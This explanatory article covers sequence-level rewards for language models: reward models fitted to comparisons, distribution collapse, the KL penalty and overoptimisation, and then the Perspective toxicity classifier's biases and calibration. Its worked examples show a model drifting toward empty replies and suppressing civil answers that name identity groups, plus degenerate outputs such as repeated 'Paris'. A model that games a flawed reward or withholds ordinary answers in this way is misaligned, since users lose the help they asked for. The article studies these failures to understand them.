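# Sequence-level reward functions for language models as proxies for human preferences

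## What a sequence-level reward is and what training on it asks for

A sequence-level reward is a function that gives one number to a complete piece of text. Developers use such functions to train language models. The model writes a text, the function scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. The score stands in for something people want, such as replies that don't offend the reader. Developers can't measure offence directly, so they train on a proxy that a computer can calculate.

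This way of training is a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. Its best-known form for language is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare texts, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the network's output becomes the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this method at OpenAI to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Within a few years, RLHF had become the dominant way to fit language models to human preferences, according to Korbak (2024) in *Aligning language models with human preferences*.

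### One number for a whole text

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete response y is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

So a language model that picks tokens one at a time also defines a probability distribution over whole texts, called sequences in this field. The base model, π0, is the language model before any training on the reward, and π is the model after that training. The reward r(x, y) takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns a single number.

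The standard example in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) is a non-offensiveness reward, which gives low values to offensive sequences and higher values to the rest. The definition doesn't specify how the reward is computed. It can be the output of a toxicity classifier (a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic) or of a network fitted to people's choices. For code and mathematics, it can be the result of an automatic test.

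The score arrives only when the text is complete, and this has a cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic update for a language model: sample a response, subtract a baseline b (typically the average score for that prompt) from its reward, and change the model's parameters in the direction

(r(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y|x).

Because π(y|x) is a product of token probabilities, log π(y|x) is a sum with one term for each token, and every term has the same coefficient, r(x, y) − b. If a 200-token reply contains one slur and scores below average, the update makes all 200 tokens less likely in their positions, including the 199 harmless ones. Training still works because the harmless tokens also appear in replies that score well, so the updates to their probabilities roughly cancel over many samples. Longer texts require more samples for this to happen.

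Several groups have tried to divide the score more finely. *DTCA* (2026) lists the main approaches, including feedback on each step of a solution and methods that redistribute a final reward over tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) keeps a response-level score but varies how strongly it affects the update at each token position. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. For example, a reward of 0.9 split 70/30 between two sentences gives them 0.63 and 0.27. The shares add up to the original reward, and the sign of the sequence-level signal still determines whether the tokens become more or less likely. Because these methods only spread one judgement over a text, they do not correct any flaws in r(x, y) as a measure of what people want.

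There are still good reasons to score whole texts. Whether a text is offensive often depends on how it ends, since a writer may quote an insult in order to condemn it. People also find it easier to judge a finished reply than to say which of its words are at fault. But a sequence-level reward cannot easily express a preference about many texts taken together. Korbak gives the example of a developer who wants half of a model's texts to mention women. No single text meets or breaks that requirement, so there is no obvious score to give each one.

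### From comparisons to a score

For many preferences, nobody knows how to write r down. Developers could ask people to grade texts, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained grades, and that comparisons were almost as useful as grades in tests on synthetic tasks. Developers therefore usually build r from comparison labels, each of which records that a rater preferred response a to response b for the same prompt.

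A comparison label contains no score. To extract one, assume that every response has a score and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose one response over the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the exponential is exp(−1), about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Raters should then pick a in about 73 comparisons out of 100. A gap of 2 between the scores would raise that to 88, and a gap of 3 to 95.

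A reward model is a neural network that takes the prompt and the response as input and outputs r. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choices. When raters pick the best of four responses, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, the formula becomes the exponential of the chosen response's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

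The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 2 means nothing by itself. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the base model. The formula also assumes that one score applies to all raters. A 73 to 27 split gives a fitted difference of 1 whether each rater wavers or the raters form two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

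### Why reward alone leads to one text

With r in hand, the obvious aim is a model whose texts score well on average. The average for a prompt x is the expected reward,

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Training on samples from the model has a practical attraction here. The reward falls on whatever the model currently writes, so, as *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog version of the 2022 paper, points out, a model could quickly learn to avoid curse words and then spend the rest of training on subtler kinds of toxicity.

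The difficulty lies in which reply maximizes the reward. Suppose a model has only four possible replies to a prompt, and a classifier supplies the reward. The base model gives a civil answer with probability 0.50, and that answer has a reward of 0.90. A second answer, with probability 0.20, is just as civil, but its reward is only 0.40 because the classifier scores it too low for naming an identity group. An insult has probability 0.25 and a reward of 0.05. An empty reply has probability 0.05 and the highest reward, 0.99, because it contains nothing offensive.

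The expected reward of the base model is about 0.59. An average cannot exceed the largest reward, and it equals that reward only when all the probability is on texts that earn it. The model with the highest expected reward therefore always returns the empty reply, for an average of 0.99. Any probability left on the civil answer lowers that average. If several texts share the top score, an optimal model can divide its probability among them in any way, but it gives every other text zero probability.

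This is distribution collapse, in which the model comes to produce only a few top-scoring texts. Bad rewards make it worse but do not cause it. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if r captured human preferences exactly for every possible text, maximising it would leave a model that writes only the single best text, and nobody would want such a model. A user who asked for a bedtime story every evening would get the same one each time. Better exploration during training would not help, because the optimum itself is a model that writes only one text.

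Several readers of the blog version objected to this claim, replying that for many prompts one should want the best output, and that if variety matters it belongs in the reward. The 2022 paper partly concedes this for tasks such as translation, where a user may care only about the best result, but it argues that a full distribution is still useful there because it shows how uncertain the model is and because a language model's most probable output is often poor. The objectors have a fair point about diversity itself, but the stronger reason to worry about collapse is that the optimum depends on r only where r is highest. An error in the reward for any other text may do no harm, but if an error gives a text the highest reward, that text becomes the model's entire output. In the four-reply example, the classifier is right about the insult and the first civil answer, but this does not affect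 the result.

Training runs show the same tendency. The blog version reproduces an experiment in which the reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many sentences earn the full reward, and a second mention earns nothing extra, yet the trained model settled into a narrow range of texts that repeated "Paris" as often as possible. Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a model trained to produce positive sentiment, with no constraint on how far it could drift from the original model. Two continuations of the same story opening began with the same words and soon reached "easily easily easily!"

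The objective gives a model the same score whether it produces one valid sentence or a million, so the Paris result needs another explanation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces it to the way training moves toward the optimum. In a simplified model of training, each reply i has a probability p(i) and an advantage a(i), the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The logarithm of the ratio p(i)/p(j) then changes at the rate p(i)a(i) − p(j)a(j). If two replies have the same above-average reward, the more probable one gets the larger increase, which makes it more probable still. Its lead keeps growing as long as some worse reply has a nonzero probability.

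Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which makes the resulting probabilities proportional to reward. This preserves variety but doesn't correct a flawed reward. For the four replies above, it would give the empty reply the highest probability, 0.42.

### The KL penalty and the target distribution

The standard way to oppose collapse is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

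KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x))

It takes the texts that the trained model writes and averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the trained model makes them than the base model did. If the two models agree, it is zero. A model that always returns the empty reply has made a text of probability 0.05 certain, and its divergence is log(1/0.05), about 3.0. The new objective subtracts this distance, with a coefficient β that sets its price:

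J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π0)

At β = 1, the always-empty model now scores 0.99 − 3.0, or about −2.0, far below the base model's 0.59. At β = 0.02, the penalty is only 0.06, so the always-empty model scores 0.93, more than the 0.89 for a model that always gives the first civil answer.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps the model within the range of texts where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, it also helped define the task, because raters judged only whether a continuation was, say, cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

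The objective with the penalty has an optimum that one can write down exactly. Put both terms under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / (π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))

The expression π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) is positive but does not add up to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it, and the result is a proper probability distribution:

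π⋆(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π⋆ coincide, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula in passing. Korbak proves it, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof and recommends thinking of the whole procedure as an attempt to match a target distribution. The choice of π0, r and β determines that target distribution.

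The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds. For two responses a and b,

π⋆(a|x) / π⋆(b|x) = (π0(a|x) / π0(b|x)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If r comes from a Bradley–Terry fit and β is 1, the second factor equals the odds that raters prefer a to b. If a wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the factor is about 2.7. At β = 0.1 it is 2.7 to the tenth power, roughly 22,000. With a small β, the model therefore chooses a over b almost every time, even though only a moderate majority of raters prefer it.

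Here is what the target looks like for the four replies.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 | Target at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Civil answer that names an identity group | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.002 | near 0 |
| Insult | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.0001 | near 0 |
| Empty reply | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
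| Expected reward | 0.59 | | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

At β = 1 the model changes little and still insults the user about one time in seven. At β = 0.1 it almost never does, as the developer wanted, but civil answers that name an identity group also fall from one reply in five to one in five hundred, and the model says nothing a fifth of the time. At β = 0.02 it says nothing nine times out of ten. The chance that the user gets a civil answer, whether or not it names an identity group, is 0.70 in the base model, 0.79 at β = 1, 0.80 at β = 0.1 and 0.10 at β = 0.02. The expected reward rises at every step, so someone who tracked only the reward would miss the final drop.

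The probabilities of the two civil answers after training depend on the base probabilities as well as the scores. The empty reply scores only 0.09 higher than the first civil answer and starts out ten times less likely. It becomes the more likely of the two when exp(0.09/β) exceeds 10, which happens when β falls below about 0.04. Above that value, the civil answer stays more likely because the base model tends to answer questions, even though the reward wrongly scores the empty reply higher.

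### The Bayesian reading and its limits

Korbak and colleagues think the penalty deserves a better justification than that it works. They read the target formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The base model is the prior. Let r(x, y) be the logarithm of the probability that y is non-offensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and at β = 1 the target becomes

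π⋆(y|x) = π0(y|x) × P(non-offensive | y) / P(non-offensive),

which is the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being non-offensive. On this view training answers a question of the form: given that a reply from this model did not offend, what was it likely to be? Treat the four rewards in the example as probabilities of this kind, and the answer is 0.76 for the first civil answer, 0.14 for the second, 0.02 for the insult and 0.08 for the empty reply.

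The reading fits best at β = 1. Algebraically, any other value can be absorbed into r. But dividing the log-probability by 0.1 raises the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had each approved the text, when one classifier has scored it once. The low values of β that developers use are therefore hard to defend as a sober updating of beliefs. Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and at 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards on the standardised scale described above.

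The framework also covers absolute preferences. Suppose a dialogue system must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave as before. Define b(y) as 1 if y contains no curse word and 0 if it does, and set the target to π0(y|x) b(y)/Z. (Korbak and colleagues swap the two values of b, as does Korbak's thesis, but the surrounding text makes the intended definition clear.) If the base model curses in a tenth of its replies, Z is 0.9. Every clean reply becomes 1.11 times as likely, so the clean replies keep their relative probabilities, and all other replies have probability zero. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. One can sample from it without training by discarding each reply that contains a curse and drawing again.

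That possibility supports the main practical benefit the 2022 paper claims for its view, which is that it separates choosing the target from getting a model to match it. Either task can fail by itself. A developer could write down a target, sample from it by some slow method, and find out whether people like the results before training a model to match it.

The paper also doubts that reinforcement learning is the right framework. Maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, while a method that pulls the model toward a target distribution without maximising a reward does about as well as RLHF. The authors infer that RLHF succeeds because it pulls the model toward such a target. Readers of the blog version disputed how much can be concluded from this. One called closeness to web text "more of a hack", useful mainly because it slows changes in the model enough for the reward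 model to keep up. Another replied that people may never learn to give good feedback on hard questions, in which case staying near existing text is an important protection against bad feedback.

Which commenter is right depends on how good r is. If the reward is flawless, the penalty is mostly a drawback, because the model gives up reward to stay close to a distribution that nobody chose for its merits. But the rewards developers actually have are flawed, and the penalty limits the damage, as the empty reply shows. The second commenter's position is therefore safer to follow in practice, even if the first is right about the ideal case.

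Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β. Dymetman shows why choosing β is awkward, using a reward of 1 for outputs that pass a test and 0 for those that fail. For 90 per cent of outputs to pass, β must be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. The same β therefore gives different pass rates with different base models, and Dymetman would rather specify the pass rate directly.

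The neural network being trained may also be unable to match the target. Dymetman built a small example with 27 possible texts, each three tokens long, and a reward of 1 for the nine texts whose first and last tokens agree. The model in training chose each token by looking only at the one before it, so it could not learn the rule exactly. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of its probability on three texts, each of which repeated a single token. At β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on one text. The filtered model would have given about half of the probability to the other six rewarded texts, and a model with the same limitation could have come nearly twice as close to the filtered model. The example is far simpler than a chatbot, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction with no formal guarantee, but the example shows that a penalty meant to preserve the base model's variety can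 fail to do so when β is small.

Even a policy that matches the target distribution perfectly may produce a narrow range of outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that with weak regularisation the target itself tends to concentrate its probability, as in the last column of the table above. Some developers of reasoning models have nonetheless dropped the KL penalty because they consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning.

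### Where reward and preference part

So far we have taken r as given. A mismatch between people's preferences and the model trained on r can arise at three points.

One gap lies between what people want and the judgement that a rater records. A rater asked only whether a reply is offensive will correctly mark an empty reply as harmless, even though the person who asked the question wanted an answer. The choice of rater, the instructions and the pay also affect the judgement. Korbak and colleagues observe that most RLHF studies up to 2022 hired workers either from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that such workers often disagree with one another. Korbak says that "human preferences" in the thesis means the preferences of the system's designers. Ziegler and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own evaluation. If the raters who supplied the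 training labels also judge the final model, a good result shows that the model suits those raters but leaves open whether their choices captured what mattered.

The fitted score can also differ from the recorded judgement. Any reader would accept the second civil answer, but the classifier gives it 0.40 because it has learned to associate the name of a group with abuse. Errors like this can look small in a test of average accuracy, but optimisation magnifies them. At β = 0.1, the misjudged reply becomes about ninety times rarer than it was in the base model.

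The last gap is between ordinary text and text that training has optimised for the score. A reward model learns from samples of the base model's writing, and its scores can match raters' judgements on nearly all of them. Training then moves the model toward texts that those samples did not contain. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a shift in distribution, and they collected new labels during some of their runs to counter it. The odds rule shows roughly how far the shift can go. A text that the base model finds a million times less likely than a normal reply becomes equally likely in the target distribution if its score is higher by β log(1,000,000), or 13.8β. At the β of 0.03 used for Reddit summaries, that is 0.41, less than half a standard deviation of the scores on ordinary text. Actual training runs stop well short of the target, which gives some protection. But overrating even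 a few strange texts by that much is enough to shift the target towards them, and raters who saw only samples from the base model would almost never have seen one. Past some point, the score can keep rising while people's opinion of the text falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

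## How a toxicity classifier turns offensiveness into a number

For most of the past decade, researchers used Perspective API to score how offensive a text was. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched this free web service in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. A program sends Perspective a text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

Developers of language models then found a second use for Perspective. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's head of engineering, Lucy Vasserman, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a sequence-level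 reward for inoffensive text.

### From ten raters to one score

Jigsaw wanted to stop abuse from driving people out of online discussions. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw also cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27 per cent of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* accordingly defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

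So the score reflects the preference of an imagined reader who wants to stay in the conversation, but real readers vary. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that such posts hold some readers' attention even if they repel others.

Jigsaw hired crowd workers to judge comments, including some from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, rather than measuring whether anyone left a discussion. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". But Jigsaw changed the definition of toxicity in its instructions, telling workers to look for comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

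The published definition requires both conditions, but the rater instructions require only one. Calling the referee an idiot in a thread where everyone else is doing the same is rude, but it won't make anyone leave. A graphic account of surgery, posted in good faith, may drive readers away without being rude or unreasonable. Raters who follow the instructions should mark both comments as toxic, although neither is toxic under the published definition. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw trained its model on labels that do not match the definition it gives to users.

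The next step is to turn the ratings into a number. ModsysML's *Google*, a software maker's copy of Jigsaw's documentation, explains that the label is the share of raters who tagged the comment as toxic. If six out of ten did so, the label is 0.6. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, followed an early Jigsaw paper when they built a classifier of their own, and trained it to minimise the cross-entropy between the label y and the score s:

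−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

For a single text, the training loss is lowest when the score s equals the label y. For a group of texts that the network cannot tell apart, it is lowest when s equals the average of their labels. The raw score therefore estimates the fraction of raters who would tag a text like this one as toxic. It doesn't measure how strongly they would object. A comment that mildly annoys all ten raters gets a label of 1, while one that horrifies three and doesn't bother the other seven gets 0.3.

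### A judgement on the text alone

Perspective receives a string of characters, with no information about who wrote it or whom it addresses. Programs can send the earlier conversation in a separate field, but according to the documentation that ModsysML copied, this does not change the score. The crowd workers had no conversational context either. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found in controlled experiments that people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had the context.

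Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of an input, or roughly 80 words, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. Many forum comments fit within it, but a chatbot's answer can run to several thousand characters. An insult in the last paragraph of such an answer would not change the score, and so would not affect the reward.

A few hard cases show which of these limits matter most. The sentence "I am a gay man" needs no context at all, yet early versions of the classifier gave it a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, investigated the error at Jigsaw. Their training data consisted of 127,820 Wikipedia comments, and the word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic ones but in only 0.5 per cent of comments overall. In a test set from the same source, 9.6 per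 cent of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58,

or six times the general rate. A network with few harmless uses of the word to learn from can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse. More careful raters would not have prevented this. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page for students of machine learning, recounts that the Jigsaw team had audited the raters' labels for accuracy, and that users still found the problem afterwards. Fortune (2017) reported a score of 87 per cent for "I am a gay black woman".

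To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words to the training data. They tested the change on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. The chance that a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The gain was modest, and the method depends on someone listing the right words in advance (the team listed 51). In later documentation, Jigsaw still warned of higher scores for comments with words such as "black", "muslim" and "gay".

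Reclaimed slurs are a harder problem, which more training data cannot solve. A word that may be affectionate among members of the group it refers to is abuse when it comes from a hostile stranger. If both write the same sentence, a classifier that sees only the text must give them the same score. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies in which Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs disproportionately. The problem matters less for text written by a language model. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no identity and so cannot safely use reclaimed terms as a group member can, although they accept that avoiding these terms would be wrong for some applications.

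Counterspeech often repeats an insult to condemn it, as in "Calling refugees vermin is disgusting". The wording alone makes the condemnation clear, so a better classifier could label the sentence correctly without knowing the speaker. But Hartmann and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that existing systems label such replies as hateful.

The classifier also errs in the other direction, by scoring polite attacks too low. A commenter can write, without using a rude word, that people of a certain religion will never belong here. Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* raised this objection in 2017, the year Perspective launched, and Kumar, Kelley and colleagues later gathered evidence for it in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and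 4chan, then studied the 200 comments on which these people and Perspective disagreed most. Of the 100 that Perspective had scored too low, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

Of the 100 comments that the classifier had scored too high, 82 per cent contained profanity that the raters did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. According to Surge AI, a company that tested the classifier, Jigsaw's instructions told raters not to label friendly profanity as toxic, yet three examples of it all scored above 0.92. The network had apparently learned to treat profane words as toxic without learning the exception for friendly uses. Small changes in spelling also had large effects on the score. Kumar and colleagues found that one profane expression scored 0.93 with spaces between its words and 0.21 without them. Their data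 come from 2019 and 2020, and Jigsaw later adopted a model that works on characters, which may handle missing spaces better.

When the score serves as a reward, the classifier's errors on profanity and polite attacks compound each other, because a model can gain more by avoiding certain words than by avoiding hostility.

### Whether the score is a probability

Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities. They say a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not more severely toxic. Hartmann and colleagues deny that the score corresponds to any real-world quantity, such as the prevalence of toxic text, its severity or agreement among raters. The two descriptions conflict less than they appear to because Jigsaw makes an adjustment after training.

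A classifier is calibrated if 70 per cent of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for every other score. A classifier can be calibrated only for a particular collection of texts. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues report that Jigsaw calibrated its scores with isotonic regression, a method that replaces each raw score with the rate of toxicity observed among texts with similar scores, while keeping the scores in order. They understood the main purpose to be keeping a cut-off such as 0.8 useful to moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, half of the texts Jigsaw used for this were toxic.

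Hardly any real collection looks like that. Let p be the share of toxic texts in the collection a developer actually has. If toxic texts receive the same spread of scores everywhere, and harmless texts do too, then Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | s) = s p / (s p + (1 − s)(1 − p)).

When p is 0.5, this reduces to s, so Welbl and colleagues are right about a collection like Jigsaw's. At the 9.6 per cent rate of the Wikipedia comments, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.20. If one text in a hundred is toxic, the probability is about 0.02 for a score of 0.7 and 0.08 for a score of 0.9.

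Vidgen and colleagues measured the discrepancy on tweets to candidates in the 2017 UK general election. They chose 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores from 0 to 1, and five trained annotators labelled each one. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had about a 0.2 probability of being toxic. The base rate probably does not explain the whole gap. If the scores were accurate probabilities, about 500 of the tweets would be toxic, but the strictest annotator marked 103 and the most lenient marked 12, so some of the gap depends on who is judging.

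Kumar and colleagues' accuracy figures imply a similar pattern among American raters. In the table, a comment counts as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic".

| Perspective score | Share of comments that raters found toxic |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 19% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 51% |

Correcting a toxicity score for the base rate never changes the order of two texts, so a moderator who only wants to read the worst comments first can ignore the correction. It matters for a reward, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the Bayesian interpretation that Korbak and colleagues proposed, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is non-offensive. If a developer treats a score of 0.7 as the probability of toxicity, then at β = 1 the target distribution multiplies the text's probability under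 the base model by 0.3 before rescaling. If the true probability of toxicity is 0.2, the factor should be 0.8, and the developer would suppress mostly harmless text far more than the evidence justifies.

### Tests against human judgement

Researchers have often used Perspective to measure things other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Gervais, Dye and Chin on tweets by members of the US Congress, which human coders had labelled as civil or uncivil. The test used F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil) with recall (the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 1, and Perspective scored no higher than 0.33 at any cut-off the researchers chose. Jigsaw did not set out to detect political incivility, so the result reflects more poorly on researchers who had treated incivility and toxicity as interchangeable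 than on the classifier.

In a 2021 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. If the reward were 1 minus the score, the Hindi insult would receive 0.90 and the English one 0.03. The classifier may not have been trained on Hindi at the time, since Rieder and Skop's list of supported languages from the same year does not include it and Jigsaw added it later. But the service returned the low score without a warning, so a user could not tell from the score whether the text was harmless or unfamiliar to the classifier.

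Dialect can bias a classifier's scores even within English. In 2019 Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington ran tweets by Black and white users through Perspective. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw’s AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, the classifier was more likely to label "Black-aligned English" as offensive, and dialect also correlated with the labels in the datasets that researchers use for training. The bias thus begins with raters who mistake ordinary expressions in an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness. Sap and colleagues proposed telling raters the author's likely dialect or race before they judge. According to Hartmann and colleagues, outsiders cannot establish how much of Perspective's own bias comes from its raters, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were.

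Welbl and colleagues checked whether the dialect gap in the scores matched human judgement. They had a language model continue tweets in African-American English and in white-aligned English, 25 times each. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 72 per cent of the African-American English tweets and 59 per cent of the white-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 samples from each group and gave them almost equal average toxicity ratings, 0.11 and 0.10. The comparison is imperfect, because the classifier figures reflect the worst of 25 attempts while the human ratings are averages, and 100 samples leave a margin of error of several points.

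Text from a language model also differs from the forum comments on which Jigsaw trained the classifier. For example, RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark in which a model continues 100,000 openings from English web pages, stops each continuation after 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues noticed that this can cut off the last word, and that the remaining fragment, such as "ass" from "assistant", can set off the classifier.

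RealToxicityPrompts also showed how much the scores could change over time. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without letting users choose a version or publishing a full record of changes. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language evolve, but it meant that old and new scores were no longer comparable. According to a summary by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in 2023 and found that about 10,000 had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way. This was a net fall of 49 per cent, which implies that about 20,000 prompts had originally counted as toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, even though the models had not changed.

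### The closure and the replacements

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, and says it will not help users directly with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement or score a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use as a fixed point of comparison, but not to score other text.

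Hartmann and colleagues warn against inferring from Perspective's many documented faults that almost any successor would be better. Its failures are unusually well known because Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and its own findings of bias, and because outsiders could test the service for free. Perspective's closed competitors have had no comparable scrutiny. Perspective also detected hate speech better than academic models did in realistic conditions, although it did poorly in absolute terms.

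The closest substitute for Perspective is Detoxify, an open classifier from the company Unitary. Anyone can download and keep a copy, so silent retraining can't change its scores. But Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and Unitary warns in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. In a reply to a user, Unitary suggested 0.7 as a starting threshold, by analogy with Perspective, though a threshold that suits one classifier may not suit another.

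OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free online service that sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Developers don't have to run a classifier themselves, and separate categories are more informative than one general score. But like Perspective, the endpoint makes developers dependent on an outside provider. They access it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can replace the model without developers changing anything. OpenAI could also withdraw the service.

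Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models that check whether a text violates a written policy supplied with it. The policy can permit quoting an insult to condemn it, or profanity among friends, and a developer can revise it without collecting new labels. Some websites use general-purpose language models in a similar way. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, a user who asked what would replace Perspective was advised to use such models.

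A written policy makes the definition visible, whereas most of Perspective's users did not see the "or" in its definition. It also lets whoever writes the policy choose the definition, and Hartmann and colleagues find that developers track policy wording no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. Two groups that run the same guard model with different policies can get scores for the same reply that differ as much as Perspective's did before and after retraining.

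## What happened when language models were optimised against toxicity scores

Developers can use a toxicity score to remove high-scoring documents from a language model's training data, to discard high-scoring outputs, or to train the model with a reward that falls as the score rises. Like reinforcement learning, filtering moves the model towards text that a classifier scores as harmless, so the classifier's errors affect the result in much the same way. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested both kinds of filter and compared the classifier's scores with human ratings.

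### Lower scores, more false alarms

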